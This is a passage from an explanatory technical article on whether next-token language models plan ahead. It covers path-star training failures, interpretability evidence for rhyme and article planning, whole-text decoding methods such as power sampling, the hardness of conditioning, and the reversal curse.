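The theorem therefore describes a network that training failed to find in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment. Their models had almost no loss on the training examples but a high loss on new ones. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Frydenlund's models also failed in his 2025 experiments, where he generated new examples throughout training, up to 100 million in total. They did not learn the original task even on maps with only nine places, although solving it would have lowered their loss.

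This supports the view of Blondel and colleagues that the difficulty is reaching the best solution. It also means we can't infer from the theorem that a particular trained model has learned to look ahead.

### Predicting more than the next token

One remedy is to make the model predict several future tokens at each position. At place 40 in the example, it would have to predict both 8 and 25 without having seen either. Predicting 25 takes one backward step from the destination, so the model gets the practice in working backward that the shortcut had removed.

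Training a model to predict several tokens at once helps only some of the time. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports a test on maps with five roads and paths of length five. Models that predicted four tokens at once failed, and only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens got every test route right. Earlier multi-token methods also require extra computation. In the versions tested in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025), each additional predicted token needs another transformer block.

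Predicting a summary of the future can be easier than predicting exact tokens at exact positions. For example, a model can predict which tokens will appear in the rest of the answer without giving their order. Frydenlund tried this on the path-star puzzle and found that ranking future tokens by how soon they appear worked better. He also describes a method in which one network compresses the upcoming tokens into a short code, and the language model learns to predict that code before it writes.

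### Rewarding the whole answer

Reinforcement learning changes the training signal differently. For a route, the reward could depend on whether it reaches the destination. The model trains on its own output, so it is never given the correct earlier tokens.

Training with a reward doesn't alone solve the path-star puzzle. Teacher forcing already gives the model the correct first step in every training example, whereas the reward shows only whether the model's choice was right. If there are more than two paths, a failed attempt doesn't show which one was correct. A model that has to answer immediately must still discover how to trace the whole path back from the goal.

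Training a model on its own successful attempts can help when the model can write out its working first, because it can then trace the route backwards before answering. Suppose there are five roads, and the model traces backwards in 1% of its attempts, always successfully. In the other 99% it guesses and is right one time in five. If developers train the model to imitate only the successful attempts, the odds of tracing backwards become five times higher with each round, going from 1:99 to 5:99 to 25:99. After five rounds, the model traces backwards 97% of the time. But if it never traces backwards to begin with, there are no such attempts for it to imitate.

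Rewarding correct answers may help less with the tasks in *Roll the dice*, which call for many different answers. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but they point out that it aims to improve each individual answer, and that it is unclear how to make the method encourage originality and variety.

Of these remedies, reinforcement learning is the best documented in leading models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have both described using it to train models that reason before they answer. DeepSeek also trained DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, to predict the next two tokens instead of only one. It may not have done this to improve planning, since predicting several tokens at once can also make text generation faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use reinforcement learning too, but they haven't published enough about their training to show whether their latest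 models also learn to predict several tokens or summaries of future text. The path-star experiments tested small models without reinforcement learning, so their failure rates don't directly apply to any of these systems.

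## Do trained models prepare for words they have not yet written?

The path-star experiments show that training can fail to teach lookahead, but not whether models trained on ordinary writing have learned it. The models' output can't show this either, because a system that recalculates the odds at every word can write the same text as one that plans ahead. Researchers therefore examine a model's activations, the numbers its network computes at each layer for each token, and change some of them to see how the text changes. They often use rhyming couplets, because when the model starts the second line, the first already restricts how it can end.

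### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose a model is about to write a line that will end in "rabbit". Researchers might find any of the following:

- **Decoding:** a probe, which is a small program trained to read activations, can tell before the line begins that "rabbit" is coming.
- **Forward planning:** changing the activations that represent "rabbit" changes the last word.
- **Backward planning:** changing them also changes the earlier words, so that they lead up to a different ending.

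*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) attributes latent planning to a model only if it shows both forward and backward planning. Decoding a future token from the model's internal state is not enough. The paper illustrates this with a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Once the model has reached 4, a probe could probably predict that it will write 12 four numbers later. But the model only has to add 2 each time, so it doesn't need to represent 12 until it reaches 10. Probes can also detect information that a model never uses.

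A model can also plan forward without planning backward. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But Austin has no influence on the word "is", because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" is different, because "an" depends on the noun. Suppose the noun is "accountant" with probability 0.7, "bookkeeper" with 0.2 and "cashier" with 0.1. The right probability for "an" is then 0.7, and a model can only get it by taking into account nouns it hasn't written yet. If "an" follows in just 20% of similar sentences, a model that uses that frequency has a loss of 2.3 bits when the next word is "an", while a model that considers the nouns has a loss of about 0.5 bits. Ordinary next-token training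 therefore rewards this kind of lookahead.

### Computed for later, or useful anyway?

A transformer reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it could compute something early and use it many words later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, compare two explanations of why information useful for later words appears early. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with a later word, even though it doesn't help with the next one. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next word also happens to be useful later.

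"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" (Wu et al., 2024) showed that a transformer can learn pre-caching on artificial data, meaning it computes information that doesn't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones. On ordinary language, the results were better explained by breadcrumbs, where the information computed to predict the next token also happens to be useful later. This was especially true in smaller models, and pre-caching became more important as models grew.

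The breadcrumbs explanation is compatible with latent planning. If a model works out "accountant" in order to choose "an", the noun helps it predict the current word, so this isn't pre-caching. It is still backward planning, because the noun affects the word before it.

If pre-caching matters little in practice, developers could train "myopic" models, in which all the computation at each position goes toward predicting the next token. Wu and colleagues suggest that such models might be easier to understand and therefore safer.

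### A rabbit at the line break

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of parts of the network out of 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as a word or a sound. They used the copy to trace which features led to a given word, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

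Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

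The earlier words changed too, since "like a starving" would make no sense before "habit". In the trace, the "rabbit" features influenced the earlier words by activating other features that typically precede comparisons such as "like a". The researchers also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding "green" at different tokens, but this changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

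They then added the features for "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases, often building the line toward it even though it didn't rhyme. In a poem about boxes of books, for example, the model wrote that the stories made the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

The 70% figure measures how often an artificially added word can control a line, not how often the model plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may have written without planning, or their copy of the model may have lacked the right features. They say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they offer the examples as proof that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is.

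### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's activations, so they have looked for similar mechanisms in models whose parameters anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences like the one about the accountant. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that required it. The two smallest always chose "a", which is more common in English.

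In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated features for choosing an article, and these promoted "an". Setting the noun features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making the noun features five times as strong greatly improved its performance. The same boost also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests they had the beginnings of the same mechanism. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

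The noun features seem to promote "an" largely through intermediate features, because their effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen changed them while holding all the other features fixed. The model probably doesn't just treat "an accountant" as one long word either, because similar features played a role in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where "is 1" is unlikely to be a stock phrase. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do this subtraction and still write "there are 1 dog". The researchers had less success with the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

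In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in all 23 open models they studied, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and changed the activations at the question mark to favour the other noun. This changed how often the models gave each answer and which article they wrote before it.

### Where does a model keep the rhyme?

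Maar and colleagues used a simple method called steering. To push a model from the "-ing" rhyme to the "-ight" rhyme, for example, they averaged its activations at the end of many first lines of each kind and subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token of a new first line. Across ten families of rhymes, most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the one matching the first line without steering.

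This worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break the effect was strong only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) obtained a similar result by copying activations from one run to another. They gave a model a line ending in "fright", replaced the activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear", and let the model continue. If the second line rhymed with "fear", the model must have used information from that position. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activations at every layer.

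| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing only one layer at the line break gave a best result of 63% for Gemma-3-27B. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. A separate steering test with more data gave the same pattern.

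In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depends on the last word up to about layer 30, and on the line break after that. Five attention heads, the units that move information between positions, copy most of the information from the word to the line break. Replacing only the information that passed through these heads redirected the rhyme 57% of the time.

Probes detected information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. But replacing that information made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. A researcher relying on probes alone would have concluded that all three models used the line break in the same way.

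The results at the last word are harder to interpret. "Fright" is the word that the second line has to rhyme with, so changing the activations there may only change how the model reads the first line, which wouldn't show that it has chosen anything in advance. Success at the line break is stronger evidence, because the model must have copied the information there before starting the second line. But it may have copied only the sound "-ight" and not a particular word.

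Failure at the line break doesn't rule out planning either. A transformer can attend to "fright" whenever it generates a token, so it doesn't need to store the rhyme anywhere else. Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so their test concerns forward planning.

### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues gave Gemma2 9B a first line that ended in "a bird's wing", and it continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words before "light" seem to prepare for it, but a few examples could be luck.

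To test this more widely, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, nothing in the text showed that the word should rhyme. If the model still supplied a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, the rest of the second line must have made that family more likely. All the models passed this test. Lines written under steering predicted the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines predicted the original one.

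Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen-3. They had the models continue 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for the sound that ended the first line and added features for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they compared the words written under steering with the original words. With the steering still on, the new rhyme was equally likely after either, so the changed words had not made it more likely.

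Their traces suggest this is because the larger Qwen models write most of the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that detect the end of a line of poetry cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with. Maar and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma2 9B, where two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line.

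Only a small minority of couplets showed planning over a shorter distance. For instance, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen added features of this kind to the openings of 100 children's stories. The models often wrote the chosen word, and larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around it, but the results depended heavily on how strongly the researchers boosted the features.

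### Planning and improvising in code

Programs also contain early tokens that depend on later ones. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on short programming tasks. They looked for features that promoted a later token while the model was still choosing an earlier one. They counted this as planning if suppressing the features changed the next token and at least one token after it, and removed the later token from the program.

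In one task, the model had to write a Python program that sorted a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from zero, so the program needs the number 1 to refer to that item. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model wrote the comma that comes before the instruction about what to sort by. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

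The researchers examined 60 tasks the model could solve and could classify 24 of them, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. They set some cases aside because the later token was already in the prompt, so the model might only have been copying it. In others, suppressing the features produced nonsense, so the intervention might have damaged the model rather than removed a plan.

The version of Gemma in these tests had been further trained to follow requests, which is called instruction tuning. The base version, without that training, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time.

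The base model often planned ahead too, but for the wrong token. In a task that called for a formula, it had features for a correct "2" and for an incorrect minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, it wrote the right one. This suggests that next-token training had already taught the model some lookahead and that instruction tuning improved its choice of which tokens to plan for.

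Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning might encourage planning more strongly, because a model trained on its own output has to continue from a wrong "a" instead of receiving the correct "an".

### Why the studies disagree

Nainani and colleagues also gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" influenced its output only at the last word. They concluded that the model had improvised the rhyme. However, Maar and colleagues found planning for rhymes in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

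Part of the difference is that Nainani and colleagues looked for a particular future word, while Maar and colleagues looked for a family of rhymes. A model that favours words that suit an "-ight" ending but remains equally likely to finish with "light", "night" or "sight" would pass the test for a rhyme family without having chosen a word. Nainani and colleagues also tested only this one couplet.

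The standard for backward planning also differs. Nainani and colleagues require only that suppressing a feature removes the planned word and changes the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen require the new words to suit the new ending better than the old ones did. Hanna and Ameisen's Qwen couplets might have counted as planning by the looser standard, since steering did change the earlier words.

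The interventions may also carry different information. Hanna and Ameisen changed features they had selected for representing sounds. Maar and colleagues used the average difference between two sets of first lines, which includes any differences besides sound. If lines ending in "-ight" are more often about the night, the steering could push the second line towards that subject. A word such as "night" would then be easier to guess even if the model had not prepared for a rhyme.

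Differences between models account for some of the remaining disagreement. Within a model family, larger models usually show more planning. But Llama-3.1-70B made almost no use of the line break, while the smaller Gemma-3-27B relied on it. Ma and Rui don't know which difference in architecture or training is responsible.

### A newer Claude model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, includes a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test uses a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later, on average across a thousand prompts.

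After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" before it reached the rhyme, so it was planning backward from the rhyme word.

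This evidence comes from only one couplet. Because the researchers made the exchange at every token position, the result doesn't show where the model stored the planned word. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so this evidence doesn't bear directly on models released in 2026.

A broader test removed the strongest of these patterns at every position. Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the model still wrote fluently but became worse at rhyming poetry than a much smaller intact model. This fits the idea that rhyming depends on representations of words still to come. But the removal also nearly eliminated multi-step reasoning, so it damaged much more than planning for rhymes.

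### How far ahead?

All the causal evidence here concerns short distances. An article comes immediately before its noun or the noun's adjectives. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, and the "1" in the sorting program came eight tokens after the comma.

Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on how common each word was. Rhymes may therefore be unusual in leading a model to represent a specific word so early. Earlier researchers decoded the topic of a coming paragraph from the break before it, but Hanna and Ameisen point out that this doesn't show the model was planning.

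Whether these results answer the critics depends on what the critics mean by a plan. Choosing "rabbit" and then writing towards it is a counterexample to the claim that a model which produces one token at a time can never prepare for later words. That is still much simpler than working out a series of actions to reach a goal, which is what Kambhampati means by planning when he objects that models spend the same time on every token. Maar and colleagues accept that his objection applies to planning inside the network, but they note that people also plan ahead when they speak, despite their limited ability to plan in general.

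The short range is also partly due to the methods. Researchers can easily trace the causes of a single word, such as "rabbit" or "an", but an essay's argument or an agent's goal may not depend on any one token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest instead tracing the causes of broader actions, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, which they say few researchers have tried. These tests also leave out plans that a model writes in its chain of thought.

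## What happens when a requirement applies to the whole text?

Even a model that prepares for later words outputs only probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule then picks the token. Users usually care about the finished text, for example whether a poem ends in "love" or a program passes its tests. A rule that picks one token at a time can miss the text they want even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

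### The likeliest token and the likeliest text

Suppose a text starts with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). Three equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each text that starts with A then has probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, while the text that starts with B has probability 0.4. Always choosing the most likely next token leads to A, and so to a text half as likely as the one that starts with B.

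Lowering the temperature is a milder form of this rule. It raises each next-token probability to a power α greater than 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If α is 2, A gets 0.36 and B gets 0.16 before rescaling, so B's probability falls from 40% to 0.16/0.52, or 31%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts has the opposite effect. The three A texts get 0.04 each and the B text gets 0.16, so B's probability rises to 0.16/0.28, or 57%. Higher powers widen the difference:

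| Power | Chance of B, token by token | Chance of B, whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 57% |
| 4 | 16% | 84% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that lowering the temperature is the same as whole-text sharpening, also called power sampling. Lowering the temperature adds up the probabilities of all the texts a token could lead to and then raises the sum to a power. Power sampling raises each text's probability to the power first and then adds. It therefore favours tokens with a few likely continuations over tokens with many unlikely ones.

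Like every distribution, the sharpened one has next-token conditionals. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) relates them to the low-temperature ones through a factor that depends on the future. The factor for a token is the sum of the probabilities of its possible completions, each raised to the power α. With α = 2, the factor is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying the squared token probabilities by these factors gives 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12 for A and 0.16 × 1 = 0.16 for B, so B again has a 57% chance. The factor plays the same role as the chance of success in the formula for conditioning on success, and it is just as hard to compute for long texts.

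### Ruling out tokens one at a time

Suppose a user forbids a certain word, and two of the three endings after A contain it. That leaves two acceptable texts, one starting with A with probability 0.2 and the B text with probability 0.4. Conditioning on the text being acceptable raises B's probability to 0.4/0.6, or 67%. A simpler method blocks the forbidden word whenever it is about to appear. This method still starts with A 60% of the time and then takes the one remaining ending, so all its texts are acceptable, but only 40% start with B.

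Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, describe a model that must not write "malaria". Conditioning on this requirement would make the model less likely to begin "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". Blocking only the word itself leaves that opening as likely as before, and the model must then finish the sentence another way. Required words cause a similar problem. If a system prevents a text from ending until "good" has appeared, nothing makes the earlier words lead up to it. Kim and colleagues expected this method to produce overly long texts, and an experiment confirmed that it was a poor substitute for conditioning.

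Grammars are easier to enforce. For computer code or structured data, software can often work out which tokens leave at least one valid completion, as Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*. Allowing only those tokens avoids dead ends, but it doesn't show how likely the valid completions are. Requirements such as politeness are harder to enforce because the test is often a neural network that has to read the whole text.

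### Why exact answers are hard to compute

To condition exactly on a requirement, a system needs the probability that each possible next token will lead to a text that meets it. For example, with a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, there are 10⁷⁶ different 20-token texts that end in "love", and an exact calculation of the chance of that ending has to account for all of them.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* shows there is probably no general shortcut. The proof builds a model that writes random 0s and 1s as values for the variables in a logical formula. If the values make the formula true, the model stops. Otherwise it adds one more random digit and then stops. For the formula "exactly one of x and y is true", the solutions 01 and 10 have probability 1/4 each, and the four longer texts have probability 1/8 each.

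Every next-token probability in this model is easy to compute, but finding the most likely text is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability and a large family of related problems. Whenever the formula has a solution, the most likely text is a solution, so a method that always found the most likely text would solve satisfiability.

Fixing the length of the text causes a related difficulty. The chance that the model stops after exactly two digits is 2/4, which is the number of solutions divided by the number of possible choices. Computing this chance for a given formula means counting its solutions, which researchers believe is even harder than finding one. The same result applies to lines of verse with a fixed number of syllables.

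Kim and colleagues prove that training can't solve the problem in general either. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, then for some efficient autoregressive model and some efficient test, no efficient autoregressive model can exactly match the first model's distribution conditioned on passing the test. Their proof adapts a proof by Lin and colleagues about formulas followed by their solutions.

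Both results concern exact answers in the worst case. *Hidden Biases* also treats the model as part of the input, so it rules out a quick method that works for every model but doesn't show that any particular trained model is hard to condition. The paper suggests this difficulty explains why language models sometimes miss a metre by one syllable, but a model that is bad at counting syllables would make the same mistake.

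A requirement that a text begin with certain words is easy to meet, because the system can put them in the prefix and continue. Exact conditioning is also practical for n-gram models and others that need only a small summary of the past, because a program can work backwards through the possible summaries.

### Generate and check

The simplest remedy is to generate complete texts until one passes the test. In the example with the forbidden word, 60% of attempts pass, and two thirds of those start with B, as conditioning requires. But this method can take many attempts. When Kim and colleagues wanted 30-token texts containing "amazing" from Google's Gemma-2B, only one in 435 of its ordinary outputs qualified.

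They then trained the model to approximate the conditioned distribution and kept checking its output. The pass rate rose to 41.6%. In a second test, GPT-2 had to give stories with unhappy openings a very positive last sentence, and the pass rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. Training for "amazing" used 800,000 samples, so it reduces the total number of samples only for someone who needs more than about 1,850 such texts.

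The check guarantees that every text passes, but after training, the proportions of different texts are no longer exactly right. Kim and colleagues prove that

gap between trained model and ideal = distortion left after checking − log(pass rate)

Here the gap and the distortion are both Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are standard measures of how far one distribution is from another. Neither term on the right can be negative, so a model close to the ideal must have both little distortion and a high pass rate.

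Asking for "amazing" in the prompt also raised the pass rate, without any training. But the texts were less varied, and the word tended to appear near the start.

### Keeping many partial texts

Generate and check wastes computation on texts that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps many partial texts at once. As they grow, it weights each one by how well it meets the requirement so far, copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for tasks such as filling in missing text and following a grammar. It reports that the method needs about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that keeps a few of the most likely partial texts.

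The method can also sharpen the distribution over whole texts. Out of 1,000 texts sampled in the A/B example, about 600 start with A and 400 with B. Weighting each finished text by its own probability squares the probabilities. The A texts then have a total weight of 600 × 0.2 = 120 and the B texts 400 × 0.4 = 160, so B's share rises from 40% to 57%.

The method becomes unreliable with few partial texts. With only four, there is a 13% chance that none starts with B, and later reweighting can't bring B back. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), Talwar, Nemeth and Moss found this kind of collapse in *Power-SMC* (2026), which applies sequential Monte Carlo to whole-text sharpening. They ran it with 64 partial texts and a power of 4. Within 64 tokens, a few texts carried so much of the weight that the set was worth only about eight equally weighted ones.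 By the end, all 64 texts descended from six different beginnings.

### Rewriting from a random point

Karan and Du use a method that can go back and change what the model has written:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The program scores both versions by dividing each text's sharpened probability by its chance of being proposed. It keeps the new version if that scores higher. Otherwise it keeps it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
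4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

If the power is 2 and the unaltered model does the rewriting, an A text scores 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2 and the B text scores 0.4. The program therefore always accepts a change from A to B but accepts the reverse only half the time. In the long run, it holds the B text 57% of the time.

Karan and Du tested their whole-text method, with a power of 4, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with the whole-text method. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the model's score to 78.5%. Lowering the temperature at each token therefore accounted for most of the whole-text method's gain over ordinary sampling. The method added about six more points while generating nearly nine times as many tokens.

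On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B solved 62.2% with their method and 56.1% after reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems, so this comparison favours their method.

### Is a likelier text a better one?

Ten rewrites per block may be far too few to reach the sharpened distribution. Talwar and colleagues found that at a power of 4, the method mostly kept the likelier version. They also tried a simpler search that keeps the 4 likeliest of 16 partial texts every 64 tokens and copies them. They then trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved.

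| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Keeping the likeliest partial texts | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Training on the sharpened distribution | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The simple search did almost as well as sequential Monte Carlo, so the gains seem to come from finding likely texts, not from sampling the sharpened distribution accurately. Training failed on the base model because its answers became too short. Shorter texts tend to be more likely because their probability is the product of fewer token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.5, a 10-token text is about a thousand times as likely as a 20-token one, and raising both texts' probabilities to the fourth power makes it about a trillion times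 as likely.

The benefit also depends on the problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Karan and Du's method on three base models and found gains of 2 to 4 points on MATH-500. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the method gave no consistent improvement, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

Sharpening can make a majority vote worse. Suppose the three A texts reach the correct answer by different routes and the B text reaches a wrong one. The correct answer starts with 60% of the probability, so it usually wins a vote among many samples. After squaring, the wrong answer has 57% and usually wins. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared votes among eight samples across three models and three sets of problems. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5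 points. Yang, Sun and Ma found that correct answers could gain probability overall while the strongest wrong answer gained even more.

### Good probabilities and short-sighted choices

Decoding can hurt planning by ignoring information in the model's probabilities. Suppose the A and B texts are plans, and only the B plan and one of the A plans reach the goal. The probabilities after B show that it always works, so a system that looked ahead would choose B and always reach the goal. A rule that only compares the probabilities of A and B, 0.6 and 0.4, doesn't use that information. Ordinary sampling reaches the goal 60% of the time. Squaring the probabilities at each token lowers this to 54%, and always taking the most likely token lowers it to 33% if the rule breaks ties at random.

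If a model fails a planning test under the likeliest-token rule, the rule may therefore be the cause. Ordinary sampling preserves the model's whole distribution, including its mistakes. This is probably why lowering the temperature helped so much on MATH500, even though lowering it doesn't account for how each choice affects later ones.

Reinforcement learning can put information about the whole text into the next-token probabilities, so even a simple decoding rule uses it. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained this way. On 120 AIME problems, the base model's attempts were right 10.0% of the time and the trained model's 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%.

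Each replacement could change everything the base model wrote afterwards. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. The base model could therefore complete many of these answers successfully after the replacements, but its own probabilities did not favour those choices.

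## Would writing in another order, or all at once, remove the limits?

The chain rule works for any token order. In the four-sentence language, the second word is "bark" with probability 0.45, "sleep" with 0.45 and "purr" with 0.10. When the second word is "sleep", the first is "dogs" with probability 0.15/0.45, or one third. A machine that picks the second word first therefore writes "dogs sleep" with probability 0.45 × 1/3 = 0.15, the same probability as for the left-to-right machine.

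The order changes only how the uncertainty is spread over the tokens. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 products of two single digits, such as 3 × 4 = 12. Reading forward, each factor is a one-in-nine guess and the product is then certain. Reading backward, the first guess is the final 2, which ends 12 of the 81 products. A 1 comes before it in 4 of those 12, the second factor is 4 in one of those four, and the 3 is then certain. Both directions give the line the same probability:

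1/9 × 1/9 × 1 × 1 = 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/81

Exact models that sample from their unaltered probabilities would therefore produce each text with the same probability in any order. Another order can help only if its conditionals are easier to learn or compute, or if the decoding rule alters those conditionals. For example, if both machines square each conditional probability and rescale, the left-to-right machine writes "dogs bark" 62% of the time and the other machine writes it 49% of the time.

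### Reading forward and backward

In 1951 Claude Shannon noted that guessing the previous letter of a text felt much harder than guessing the next one, although people scored only slightly worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a similar difference between language models trained to predict text backward and otherwise identical models trained to predict it forward. At 405 million parameters, the backward model's average loss was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. Forward models also did better in six other languages. The gap grew with the length of the context and was much smaller in very small models, which suggests that it comes from connections between distant words. One possible explanation is that some computations are easier in one direction, as multiplying is easier than factoring.

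In *Backwards Compatible*, Luo and Love (2025) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. The forward models again did slightly better than the backward ones, while models trained on shuffled tokens did much worse. Luo and Love attribute this to the models' attention, which favours nearby tokens and those at the far end of the text, regardless of meaning. They also argue that some other studies comparing directions used setups in which the theory doesn't predict equal losses.

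The small difference had little practical effect. The forward and backward models scored about the same on BrainBench, a test of picking which of two abstracts reports the real result of an experiment.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A larger difference appears when a model has to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one it learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They then gave the model a description and asked for the name. It was right 96.7% of the time if the training texts had put the description first. If they had put the name first, it was never right and gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the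 time. Models could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt.

This failure doesn't contradict the chain rule. A sentence that starts with the name and one that starts with the description are different texts, so a distribution can make one likely and the other unlikely. The model's name-to-description probabilities may still be enough to identify the name. Suppose there are 30 equally likely names, and a model gives the description probability 0.5 after the right name and 0.001 after each of the others. A program that compared all 30 would give the right name a probability of 0.5/0.529, or about 95%, but a model that just continues from the description doesn't make that comparison.

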